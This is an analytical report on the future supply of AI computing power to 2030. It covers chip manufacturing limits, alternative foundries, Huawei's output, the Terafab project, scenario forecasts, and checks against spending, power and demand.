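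If AI designers keep needing about 1.8 times as many wafers each year, as they have recently, they would use up a doubling of their supply in about 14 months and a tenfold increase in just under four years.

Ranade's estimate applies to Intel, but TSMC makes nearly all AI accelerators. TSMC may have less room to raise output with existing tools, because it already runs its 3 nm lines close to or above their rated capacity. The estimate also assumes a fixed stock of tools. ASML's plans would nearly double the number of EUV tools by the end of 2028, which would allow much more growth if the makers of other equipment kept pace.

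## Whether other factories can fill the gap

TSMC makes nearly all AI accelerators. Its January forecast of AI revenue implies that the computing power it adds annually will grow about 2.2× a year, slower than the recent 2.5×. Starting from about 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026, annual additions would reach 160 million in 2028 at the slower rate and 205 million at the faster one. To keep growth at 2.5×, other factories would have to supply the difference of roughly 45 million H100-equivalents in 2028.

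To judge whether a proposed source can do that, a forecaster needs to know how many wafers a month it can give to AI, how much computing power each wafer provides, what share of the dies work, whether it can get memory and packaging, and when volume production starts. Wafers, computing power and yield set the maximum output:

H100-equivalents a year = wafers a month × 12 × dies per wafer × yield × H100-equivalents per die

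At 70% yield, a wafer of Rubin dies supplies about 22 accelerators, or roughly 180 H100-equivalents. Making 45 million H100-equivalents in a year would therefore take about 20,000 wafers a month. A lower estimate of six or seven Rubins per wafer, which may allow for the other chips in each rack, would raise that to nearly 70,000.

Yield depends heavily on die size, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area). Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² Huawei phone chip. If 70% of those chips work, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work at the same defect density. A manufacturer's success with phone chips is therefore a poor guide to how many large accelerators it could make.

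### Going back to 7 nm

Many 7 nm lines are still running, and manufacturers can print 7 nm chips with older DUV machines, which would help if EUV tools run short. In the March 2026 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why the industry couldn't return to 7 nm. Nvidia's A100, a 7 nm chip, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and he put the newer B100 at a little over 1,000 trillion, only about three times as many. Part of that gain came from better design, which engineers could repeat at 7 nm. He guessed that the old lines could process 150,000 wafers a month, each providing about half as much computing power as a newer wafer. That might add 50 or 100 gigawatts of AI chips.

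The loss is more than half compared with Rubin. An A100 die has 54 billion transistors and a Rubin die has 168 billion. If each 7 nm transistor did as much arithmetic as one in Rubin, a new 7 nm die would equal about 1.35 H100s, and a wafer would provide about 58 H100-equivalents. Even so, 65,000 wafers a month, less than half the capacity he assumed, would supply the missing 45 million. Real chips would probably run slower, because older transistors use more energy per operation.

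Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis objected that raw operations are the wrong measure. A large model runs on many chips at once. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, for example, served one of its models on 160 GPUs. The chips have to exchange data, and they do so much more slowly the farther apart they are.

| Where the data travel | Approximate speed | Time to move 1 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Within a chip | 50 TB per second or more | 0.02 milliseconds |
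| Between chips in a rack | 1 TB per second | 1 millisecond |
| Between racks | 0.1 TB per second | 10 milliseconds |

If the chips are weaker, the same model has to be split across more of them, so more of the data has to travel over the slow connections between them. As evidence, Dylan Patel compared Hopper with Blackwell on models from DeepSeek and Moonshot. He said that when each user receives 100 tokens a second, Blackwell performs about 20 times as well, although it can do only two or three times as much raw arithmetic.

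But Hopper and Blackwell both use TSMC's 5 nm family, so most of the 20-fold gap must come from system design rather than the node. Blackwell joins two dies in one package and 72 packages in one rack, while a standard Hopper server connects eight packages. Software can matter nearly as much. Epoch AI cites measurements in which the same type of Blackwell rack produced almost five times as many tokens with one inference program as with another.

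The comparison is therefore a good reason not to judge chips by raw operations, but it is weak evidence against 7 nm, because engineers could give a new 7 nm chip some of the same connections. Dylan Patel accepts this, and also that designers could put more 7 nm dies in a package. His stronger argument is that any such improvement would help 3 nm chips too, so 7 nm chips would still lag. It would take three 7 nm dies to match the arithmetic of one Rubin die, and some data that now stay inside one die would have to move between dies.

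Memory is a more immediate obstacle. Supplying 45 million H100-equivalents would take about 33 million of these dies. With 80 GB of HBM each, as in an H100, they would need 2.7 billion GB, about a quarter more than the entire 2025 HBM supply, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte. Packaging them would also use about half of TSMC's projected CoWoS output for 2027. As long as memory is the limiting input, putting HBM in 7 nm accelerators leaves less for Rubin chips.

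Older production lines would be most useful around 2028 or 2029, if memory supply has improved by then and EUV tools have become the constraint. Even then, using them would not avoid EUV entirely, because advanced DRAM also needs it. Dylan Patel thinks the industry might use 7 nm if it became desperate enough for compute, but he considers this unlikely.

### Intel and Samsung

Google has reportedly ordered more than three million TPUs from Intel for production in 2028 (Jacobs, *Intel stock jumps after report claims Google ordered 3 million AI chips*). The story relies on unnamed people with knowledge of the talks. Nvidia has also considered Intel as a backup manufacturer, according to a June news story that Brady reposted on an industry forum (*Google and Nvidia Consider Intel as Backup Chip Manufacturer*).

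The TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 averaged about 2.5 H100-equivalents each. Three million of them would provide 7.5 million H100-equivalents, or 15 million if the TPUs of 2028 are twice as powerful. That is a sixth to a third of the 45 million shortfall, so this order is the most promising alternative for 2028.

SemiAnalysis's figures imply that TSMC gets about 14 TPU v7s from each wafer. At that rate, the order would take 18,000 wafers a month. Outsiders can't check whether Intel will have that capacity, since neither Intel nor Samsung publishes wafer output or yields for its newest processes. If Intel's lines had twice as many defects per square millimetre as a line that gets 70% yield on a large die, their yield on that die would be 49% and the order would take about 26,000 wafers a month.

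Intel has experience with advanced equipment. In September, Intel and ASML (2026) announced that high-NA EUV tools had processed more than a million wafers and that Intel was using them in high-volume production. But Intel's main products are processors for PCs and servers, and it has little record of making large accelerators for other companies. Its chief technology officer has estimated that Intel could only double its leading-edge output with the world's current stock of chipmaking tools.

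Moving a chip design to another manufacturer can take more than a year, because each process has its own transistors and design rules. Engineers have to adapt the design, make test chips and correct mistakes. This is probably one reason Google's order is for 2028.

Intel can help sooner with packaging. Its EMIB process embeds small silicon bridges in the substrate only where two dies exchange data, which takes less silicon than a large interposer under all the dies. A company could have TSMC make its dies and Intel package them, which would relieve a shortage of CoWoS but not of 3 nm wafers or HBM.

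Samsung is the only company that makes advanced logic chips for outside customers and also makes HBM. Its newest factory, in Taylor, Texas, has begun trial production of Tesla's AI5 chip, according to *400亿美元大单！马斯克旗下Terafab考虑向ASML采购光刻机* (张, 2026), a Chinese article based partly on reports in The Information and Nikkei. Tesla plans for both Samsung and TSMC to make the AI5 at 2 nm, mainly for cars and robots. Volume production may not start in 2027, partly because Tesla's design partner gave its limited TSMC capacity to more profitable orders from Microsoft and Google.

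HardverFokusz.hu's *Az Intel és Elon Musk közös Terafabot épít* (2026) links to an October report that Anthropic is turning to Samsung for a 2 nm chip. Such orders would increase the supply of logic wafers for AI but not the supply of memory. Samsung already sells all the HBM it can make, so a new customer for its logic dies would have to compete with other buyers for that memory.

### Huawei and China's factories

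In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million AI accelerators that year, with the computing power of 880,000 H100s. It estimated 5.9 million accelerators for Nvidia, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would therefore have less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's, or 6% at the upper end of the uncertainty range.

Even this output depends on memory that China can't yet make in large quantities.

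| Huawei chip | Source of memory | Estimated output in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory instead of HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM, stretched by smuggling in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Newly smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before US export controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. Epoch infers the amount of smuggled memory from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung products, and calls this estimate speculative. SemiAnalysis had also expected HBM rather than logic dies to become Huawei's bottleneck.

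Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese HBM, Huawei would produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. The estimate excludes chips that don't use HBM, such as the 950PR, so Huawei's total could be somewhat higher. The 950PR suits prefill better than text generation, which needs faster memory.

Chinese memory output is growing quickly, but more memory alone will not be enough for Huawei to catch up with Nvidia. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, will raise its HBM production from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. Nvidia would then have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers, down from 73 times. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory would grow from 2.7-fold to about 9-fold. Together, these changes would cut Nvidia's lead in total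 computing power from about 200-fold in 2026 to about 100-fold in 2028.

Export controls on equipment explain part of the difference between the chips. SMIC, which makes most of Huawei's logic dies, can't buy EUV tools. It has to print fine features in several passes through DUV machines, which takes longer and creates more chances for error. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Rubin. SMIC's next process should increase density by only about 20%.

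The Ascend 950 has two logic dies of about 400 mm² each and performs 1 petaFLOPS at 8 bits. One Rubin die has about the same area as those two combined and performs 8.3 petaFLOPS. Transistor density accounts for a factor of two, and the remaining factor of about four comes from things like chip design, clock speed and power.

Huawei's previous chip used two dies of about 665 mm², many of them from TSMC wafers that Huawei obtained through a shell company. Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose smaller dies for the 950 because SMIC's yields are lower. At the defect density in the phone chip example, about 35% of 400 mm² dies would work, compared with 18% of 665 mm² dies.

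Tom's Hardware rates Huawei's 950PR between an H100 and an H200, about twice as high as Epoch AI does. Doubling the value of every Huawei chip would still leave the company's output below 8% of Nvidia's. An article supporting the export controls from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, reached a similar result with higher production figures. It assumed that Huawei would make 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, and estimated that their combined computing power would equal 4% of Nvidia's in the first year and 2% in the second.

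Smuggling on a huge scale wouldn't close the gap either. If Huawei obtained ten times as much foreign HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories could provide, at a cost of more than $40 billion, Epoch AI estimates that its output would reach 11% of Nvidia's. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be much more than it makes today, but at most 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

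China's prospects improve over a longer period. In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported progress on DUV tools, which China now imports. Dylan Patel expected China to have working EUV tools by 2030, but not to make many of them. ASML took five to seven years to go from working EUV tools to mass production in a factory. If China takes as long, domestic EUV will matter for forecasts of the mid-2030s but hardly for those of this decade.

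Huawei also plans to stack logic dies, which raises density without smaller transistors, but its first AI chip with this design is due in 2030. Stacking requires two good dies. At the same defect density, about half of all pairs of phone dies would work, but only 1% or 2% of pairs of 800 mm² dies.

### Terafab

In March 2026, Elon Musk announced Terafab, a joint project of Tesla and SpaceX, in response to the chip shortage. *Everything's bigger in Texas* (Hong, 2026) describes a planned factory of 100 million square feet, five times the size of the largest building in the world. It would make logic dies and memory and package them on one site. Its output is meant only for Musk's own companies (Shilov, 2026, *Elon Musk confirms discussions with TSMC about Terafab chipmaking collaboration*). Other AI developers could still benefit if those companies bought fewer chips elsewhere or rented out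 their data centres.

张 reports that Terafab has told suppliers it wants to process a million wafers a month by 2032, with 700,000 for memory and 300,000 for logic. For comparison, SEMI forecast that the whole industry's logic capacity at 7 nm and below would be 1.16 million wafers a month in 2026. Dylan Patel pointed out in March that no company makes a million wafers a month on any single node.

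At his estimate of 170,000 DRAM wafers per gigawatt, Terafab's memory output would supply about 50 gigawatts of AI chips a year, compared with Musk's stated goal of 1,000 gigawatts.

According to the latest reports, from December 3, Terafab has told ASML that it may need up to 100 EUV tools by 2030, at a cost of about $40 billion. At 3.5 tools per gigawatt, 100 tools could support about 29 gigawatts a year. The budget for the Texas site so far is $16.8 billion, less than half the cost of those tools.

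A new factory doesn't add to the supply of EUV tools. According to 张, ASML has included almost none of Terafab's potential order in its internal forecasts. If ASML ships 85 tools in 2027 and 110 a year from 2028 to 2030, Terafab's 100 would be about a quarter of the total, and other chipmakers would get fewer. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in June that the company had to make sure its own supply could support such a project (李, 2026, *ASML產能壓力浮現、Terafab龐大設備需求牽動AI晶片市場布局*). The project will raise world output above existing plans only if it leads ASML and other toolmakers to expand further, or if it uses tools that would otherwise sit idle.

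Terafab's first EUV tool has been delayed from the end of 2026 to early 2027. 张 attributes the delay to ASML, but 东方财富网's *Terafab进度延迟也不放缓脚步 据悉将向阿斯麦订购400亿美元设备* (2026) says Terafab is behind schedule and can't take delivery sooner. The second explanation fits better with an October article, Tom's Hardware's *Terafab will reportedly receive its first ASML EUV tool in mid-2027*, which warned that the machine might sit idle until the building was ready.

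### Why the process is harder than the building

A company with enough money can hire experienced contractors to build a clean room, but it still has to develop a process that carries a wafer through hundreds of steps without ruining it. If a process has 1,000 steps and each succeeds 99.9% of the time, only 37% of the wafers survive. Raising the success rate of each step to 99.99% increases that to 90%. Engineers therefore have to find and correct very small errors, and they wait about three months to see the full result of each change.

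Terafab hopes to shorten this work by licensing Intel's technology. Earlier reports, such as one by the Dutch site IO+, named Intel's 18A process, but by October the plan was to license the newer 14A, according to HardverFokusz.hu. Musk's team would build and run the factory. Even with a licence, the team would have to reproduce Intel's process on its own machines, and a newer process offers less production experience to draw on. Terafab has hired some experienced staff, including a manager who spent 18 years at Intel, according to *Musk's Terafab Scores 18 Year Intel Veteran As Foundry Manager* (Zafar, 2026).

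TSMC might provide much more. In October its chief executive, C.C. Wei, confirmed that the company was discussing Terafab with Musk, but insisted that TSMC would have to run the factory, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms it is considering Terafab chipmaking expansion with Elon Musk*. That arrangement would make Terafab more likely to succeed but less independent as a source of chips, since TSMC would need to send experienced engineers it could otherwise use at its own new plants.

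Musk is aiming for Terafab to begin volume production in the second half of 2028, a timeline that Tom's Hardware calls "highly aspirational" in *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite*. Even TSMC's new plants take one or two years after volume production begins to reach full output. If Terafab met its date and expanded as fast as TSMC does, its first lines would reach full output between late 2029 and late 2030, so it would add almost nothing to the AI compute sold in 2028. Tesla and Terafab are already considering having Intel make the AI5 in its existing factories if construction falls behind.

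## How to build a forecast of compute supply and check it

Intel, Samsung and Terafab will probably add little AI compute before 2028. A forecast to 2030 therefore depends mainly on plants and machines that TSMC, the memory makers and ASML have already planned. The forecast starts from 2025, when chip designers sold about 13 million H100-equivalents and the installed stock reached about 20 million.

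If shipments keep growing 2.5× a year, they will total about 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Voronoi's *Ranked* lists shipments by the five designers totaling 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the fourth quarter of 2025, and projecting forward from that quarter at the same growth rate gives the same total for 2026.

### Three cases up to 2030

The table multiplies the yearly growth factors for advanced wafers, AI's share of them and computing power per wafer, in that order. All three factors are assumptions.

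| Year | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.2 × 1.6 × 1.2 = 2.3 | 1.25 × 1.6 × 1.25 = 2.5 | 1.3 × 1.6 × 1.3 = 2.7 |
| 2027 | 1.15 × 1.2 × 1.4 = 1.9 | 1.2 × 1.3 × 1.5 = 2.3 | 1.3 × 1.4 × 1.6 = 2.9 |
| 2028 | 1.15 × 1.1 × 1.3 = 1.6 | 1.2 × 1.3 × 1.4 = 2.2 | 1.3 × 1.4 × 1.4 = 2.5 |
| 2029 | 1.15 × 1.05 × 1.2 = 1.4 | 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.3 = 1.9 | 1.25 × 1.3 × 1.4 = 2.3 |
| 2030 | 1.15 × 1 × 1.2 = 1.4 | 1.2 × 1.15 × 1.25 = 1.7 | 1.25 × 1.2 × 1.4 = 2.1 |

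In the middle case, AI designers get twice as many wafers in 2026 as in 2025, which roughly matches the growth in TSMC's packaging output. Their wafer supply then grows 56% a year in 2027 and 2028, in line with TSMC's January forecast for AI revenue. Computing power per wafer rises fastest in 2027 and 2028, as Rubin replaces Blackwell.

The slow case combines late factories, scarce memory and cautious buyers, and AI's share of wafers levels off at 22%. In the fast case, the share reaches 49% and wafer output grows 2.6-fold between 2026 and 2030, about as much as EUV capacity will grow if ASML carries out its plans.

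Adding each year's sales to the previous stock gives these totals, in millions of H100-equivalents:

| Year | Additions: slow | Middle | Fast | Stock: slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30 | 33 | 35 | 50 | 53 | 55 |
| 2027 | 58 | 76 | 102 | 108 | 129 | 158 |
| 2028 | 95 | 166 | 261 | 203 | 295 | 418 |
| 2029 | 138 | 311 | 593 | 341 | 606 | 1,010 |
| 2030 | 190 | 536 | 1,250 | 531 | 1,140 | 2,260 |

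Additions grow by an average of 1.7× a year in the slow case, 2.1× in the middle case and 2.5× in the fast case. The fast case continues the recent trend and reaches the EUV ceiling. The middle case stays well below that ceiling, since chips in 2030 would need only about 1.2 times Rubin's computing power per EUV pass.

In 2030 the fast case adds 6.5 times as much compute as the slow one. AI's share of wafers contributes a factor of 2.2 to that gap, computing power per wafer 1.8 and wafer output 1.6. AI's share is also the hardest of the three to predict, because it depends on what AI companies and phone makers will pay.

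Retirements hardly change the results. If owners scrapped every chip sold before 2027, the stock at the end of 2030 would be 5% smaller in the middle case and 9% smaller in the slow one. Installation delays matter more. With a one-quarter delay, about 980 million of the middle case's 1.14 billion H100-equivalents would be running at the end of 2030.

Two outside forecasts are much lower. Metaculus' *What will be the total AI compute capacity on January 1, 2028?* (2025) shows an estimate of 64.8 million H100-equivalents, from only three forecasters. That is almost certainly too low. The stock will probably pass 50 million this month, so the estimate implies that it will grow by only about 12 million in all of 2027, less than chip designers sold in 2025.

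Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* is harder to dismiss. It puts growth in AI compute at about 2.2× a year today and expects it to slow to 1.25× by 2031, mainly because of EUV tools. But growth of 1.25× adds only a quarter of the existing stock. If the stock follows the slow case through 2030, it would gain 133 million in 2031, 30% fewer than the year before. A shortage of EUV tools can stop sales from rising but wouldn't make them fall, so growth that low would probably also require weaker demand.

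### Whether the money is there

The four largest cloud companies, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, plan about $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to company figures that Fortune published in October. That is 1.8 times the roughly $410 billion they spent in 2025. Combined with the 49% annual gain in chip performance per dollar, this increase gives about 2.7× growth in annual compute additions, at the top of the range for 2026.

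That result is probably a little too high, because the 49% is an average over uneven years. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell. In 2026 most of that move was over and Rubin had hardly begun to sell, so this year's gain may be smaller. Using a longer-run figure of about 30% a year, from a footnote to an Epoch AI essay on laboratories' compute, would lower the result to 2.3×.

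Higher memory prices would also slow growth. The memory in a B300 would cost $2,600 to $8,400 more at the HBM4 prices TrendForce expects than at $15 per gigabyte, an increase equal to 6% to 19% of the accelerator's price. If customers paid that increase in full, growth would fall from 2.7× to between 2.2× and 2.5×.

Capital spending also pays for buildings and power equipment. IEEE ComSoc's *The AI Infrastructure Build-Out* gives a typical cost of $8.2 billion for a 200-megawatt AI campus: $5.6 billion (68%) for computing and network equipment, $2.2 billion for the facility and $0.4 billion for power infrastructure. If the share for computing and network equipment stays at 68%, the growth rate doesn't change. If it fell to 60% because companies were putting up buildings for later years, the check would give 2.4× instead of 2.7×.

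The four companies are also only part of the market. According to Epoch AI, they and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. If companies that make 70% of purchases increase them 2.7× and everyone else doubles theirs, total purchases grow 2.5×. The middle case for 2026 still looks reasonable after all these corrections.

The later years are a harder test. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis puts AI capital spending at a little over $1 trillion in 2026. If performance per dollar improves 1.4× a year from there, spending has to grow as follows:

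| Year | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1.4 trillion | $1.7 trillion | $2.1 trillion |
| 2028 | $1.6 trillion | $2.6 trillion | $3.8 trillion |
| 2029 | $1.7 trillion | $3.5 trillion | $6.2 trillion |
| 2030 | $1.7 trillion | $4.3 trillion | $9.2 trillion |

The slow case is therefore roughly what would happen if spending stopped growing after 2028. The middle case costs about $8.8 trillion from 2026 to 2029. That is within the range a well-informed optimist expects, since Dylan Patel's firm models $11 trillion of spending from 2024 to 2029, with $6 trillion from cash and $5 trillion from debt. If performance per dollar improved only 1.3× a year, the cost for 2030 would rise from $4.3 trillion to $5.8 trillion.

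The fast case looks very hard to pay for. Epoch AI notes that $1 trillion is almost 1% of the world's yearly output, so $9.2 trillion would be close to 9% of today's output. AI would have to speed up economic growth considerably before anyone could spend that much on it.

### Whether the power is there

A power check requires knowing how much electricity each H100-equivalent uses, and published figures differ because some cover only the chips. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that those 15 million H100-equivalents need over 10 gigawatts, or about 0.7 kilowatts each. According to Epoch AI, a data centre typically draws about twice the rated power of the chips inside it. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 for roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 1.1 kilowatts each.

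Newer chips need less power for the same compute. Dylan Patel expects the world to add 30 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2026, which is 0.9 kilowatts for each of the 33 million H100-equivalents in the middle case. Rubin needs about 0.33 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The second column below assumes that the average for new capacity keeps falling.

| Year | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent (assumed) | Slow | Middle | Fast | Dylan Patel's forecast |
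|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.9 | 27 GW | 29 GW | 32 GW | 30 GW |
| 2027 | 0.65 | 38 GW | 49 GW | 67 GW | 50 GW |
| 2028 | 0.4 | 38 GW | 66 GW | 104 GW | about 70 GW |
| 2029 | 0.3 | 41 GW | 93 GW | 178 GW | 90–100 GW |
| 2030 | 0.25 | 48 GW | 134 GW | 312 GW | – |

The middle case is close to Dylan Patel's forecast, though he called a similar figure for 2028 an upper bound. In the fast case, the industry would have to secure more than 300 gigawatts in a single year unless chips became more energy-efficient about as quickly as they gained computing power per wafer.

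He also says that about 70% of new AI power capacity is going into the US. At that share, the US would add about 260 gigawatts from 2026 to 2030 in the middle case and 134 in the slow one. IEEE ComSoc cites a Brookings analysis that assumes the country will complete 183 gigawatts of new data-centre capacity through 2032, out of 509 gigawatts that companies have announced or planned. If Brookings is right, the slow case stays within the 183 gigawatts, but the middle case exceeds it around 2029 unless other countries build a much larger share.

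Forecasters disagree about whether power or chips will run short first. The Stanford calculator treats energy as the current bottleneck because energy capacity is the slowest-growing input, at 15% a year, and it limits growth in AI compute to that rate. This method has the same flaw as comparing AI compute with total wafer output. AI uses a small part of the electricity supply, so the electricity available to AI can grow much faster than the total for years.

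*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) puts US generating capacity at about 1,280 gigawatts. If AI data centres use about 50 gigawatts worldwide at the end of 2026, and 70% of that is in the US, they would take up less than 3% of US capacity. In the middle case, that share would reach about a fifth by the end of 2030, and overall growth in the power system would by then matter a great deal.

Dylan Patel took the opposite view in March. *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, an online summary of an interview with him, lists gas plants, restarted nuclear reactors and grid upgrades as sources of 20 gigawatts a year in the US, and names logic and memory as the limits by 2030. Twenty gigawatts is enough for 2026, but the middle case needs 46 in the US in 2028 and 94 in 2030, so his argument doesn't settle whether there will be enough power in those later years. He has since become more worried about politics,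 citing a ban on data centres in New York, moratoriums in Texas and a proposal in Ohio to make developers pay their neighbours' property taxes.

Chips will probably be a tighter limit than power in 2026 and 2027, since TSMC's customers have told the company so and all the main components are scarce. Power could well become the tighter limit by 2029.

Grid delays would show up earlier than that, as a widening gap between chips sold and chips in use. In the middle case, 240 million H100-equivalents would be running at the end of 2028 if installation took one quarter, but 196 million if it took two, with the same chip sales.

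### How earlier forecasts have done

Dean's forecast is the most useful to examine because it gives figures for each year and uses almost the same unit. It appeared in April 2025 with AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's scenario of very rapid AI progress, but its section on chip production doesn't depend on the rest of the scenario.

| | Dean's forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Additions in 2025 | 11 million | 13 million |
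| Stock at the end of 2025 | 18 million | 20 million |
| Additions in 2026 | 25 million | about 33 million, on trend |
| Stock at the end of 2026 | 40 million | about 53 million, on trend |
| AI data-centre spending in 2026 | $600 billion | over $1 trillion |
| AI data-centre power at the end of 2026 | 29 GW | about 50 GW |

Dean's compute forecast was good for 2025 but has become less accurate since. He expected the stock to reach 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, and even the slow case exceeds that. His forecasts of spending and power were further off than his forecast of compute. His figures for 2026 imply spending of $24,000 per H100-equivalent, while a trillion dollars for 33 million H100-equivalents is about $30,000 each. Buyers got more compute than he expected mostly by spending far more.

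His reasoning about wafers has proved less accurate than his totals. He thought a wafer shortage before 2028 was very unlikely because AI had used at most 3% of TSMC's 5 nm and 3 nm output in 2023 and the lines sometimes ran at only 70% of capacity. He didn't allow for so many designers moving to 3 nm at once. After adjusting for harder manufacturing, he assumed that packaging would grow 1.65× a year, but it has grown about 1.9× a year.

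*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a longer forecast that Epoch AI made in 2024, concluded that developers could probably carry out training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030. That would be as big a step up from the models of 2024 as GPT-4 was from GPT-2. The forecast considered power, chip manufacturing, the supply of training data and the delays that build up when many chips work together.

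The supply of chips now looks sufficient for such a run. About 20 million H100-equivalents, running at 40% of their rated 8-bit speed, could complete it in five months. That is as many as the industry had sold by the end of 2025, but only 4% of the 2030 stock in the slow case and 2% in the middle one. A developer would still have to pay for and connect them.

So far, the constraints have not appeared in the order the study expected, which was power first and chip manufacturing second. Since 2024, packaging, memory and 3 nm wafers have each limited production, while power has mostly delayed particular sites. The power shortage the study described may still occur before 2030.

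Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the largest cloud companies' capital spending had quadrupled since GPT-4's release, as Epoch had projected. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, argued that growth could continue to 2030 and named the most likely causes of a change: investors' mood, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and automated AI research. Shortages have since occurred and investors have become nervous, but neither has changed the trend much yet.

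Forecasters who underestimated compute supply during a boom can easily overestimate it afterward. Nobody has tested these methods through a fall in spending.

### How long one laboratory can outgrow the world

A laboratory can add compute faster than the world does by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI's compute grew from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. In the last of those years it grew 4.5×, while the world's stock tripled. Epoch AI's median estimates for that date, set against 16 million H100-equivalents in operation, look like this:

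| Laboratory | H100-equivalents | Share of operating stock |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 4% |

The order is uncertain. Epoch AI gives Google DeepMind a range of 1.0 to 2.5 million, because nobody outside Google knows how the company divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and products such as recommendations. The five together used less than 40% of the total. The rest ran other companies' models, recommendation systems, and AI for images, biology and robots.

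The formula used for AI's share of wafers also gives how long a laboratory's compute can keep growing faster than the world's. Its share is multiplied each year by the laboratory's growth divided by the world's. Epoch AI gives an example in which two laboratories together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute each year while the world's triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% within five. The world's compute will probably grow more slowly than that, so their share would rise faster. If OpenAI and Anthropic start from 18% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock follows the middle case, they hold 28% at the end of 2026, 46% in 2027 and 80% in 2028. Another quadrupling in 2029 would take them past 100%. If they only triple their compute each year, they reach about half of the world's total in 2029 and 79% in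 2030.

Dylan Patel expects the two to control most of the world's usable computing power by the end of 2028. He says they are taking about 30% of new capacity in 2026 and will take 40% to 50% in 2027. His own capacity figures suggest a smaller share for 2026. If each grows from about 2 gigawatts to 5, together they add 6 of the 30 gigawatts added worldwide, or a fifth. Even if they take 30% in 2026 and 45% in 2027, they would need about 60% of the capacity added in 2028 in the middle case to own or rent half of the world's stock.

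They can bid for it because they earn more from each chip than other users. Dylan Patel says computing capacity normally rents for $10 million to $15 million per megawatt a year, and that Anthropic has earned up to $50 million from a megawatt. He thinks the two would have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt to win 70% of new capacity. Google, Meta and Amazon might refuse to sell so much at any price, since they compete with the same laboratories. Patel adds that a laboratory that can't release its best model, for safety or regulatory reasons, earns less from each megawatt and can't bid as high.

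Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026 and is increasing its spending 4× a year, while OpenAI is increasing its spending 3× a year. Once the two companies' share of the world's compute stops rising, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's, which in the middle case is 1.9× in 2030. That would be a sharp slowdown for both companies, though chips and training methods would keep improving.

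### Whether demand will hold up

In May, Epoch AI estimated that token demand was growing about 10× a year and capacity 3.4×, which suggests that customers would buy all the compute in the forecast. The estimates don't show when demand will pass supply. Epoch AI put demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens per second. The upper figure assumes that every software engineer who uses AI daily uses it as heavily as some at Apple, who may reportedly spend $300 a day on tokens.

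At the end of 2025, the newest Nvidia chips, which made up only about 40% of the world's AI compute, had a capacity of 20 billion tokens per second for short requests and 6 billion for requests of 25,000 tokens. At those growth rates, the ratio of demand to supply rises about 2.9-fold a year. Demand would exceed these chips' capacity in under five months under the highest demand estimate and the capacity for longer requests, or in more than four years under the lowest estimate and the capacity for short requests.

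Prices are better evidence. Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen about 30% in 2026, which wouldn't happen if plenty of chips were idle. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) described Anthropic's paying customers hitting usage limits and outages because the company's servers couldn't keep up.

Laboratories have to order capacity long before they know how much they will need. Anthropic's finance chief, Rao, says in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's CFO Reveals the Compute Gamble That Could Sink Any AI Company* (2026) that the range of outcomes one to two years ahead is very wide because small differences in growth compound. Over two years, revenue grows 9.8-fold at 10% a month and 15.2-fold at 12%. A company that orders for 12% growth and gets 10% has paid for about 50% more capacity than it needs.

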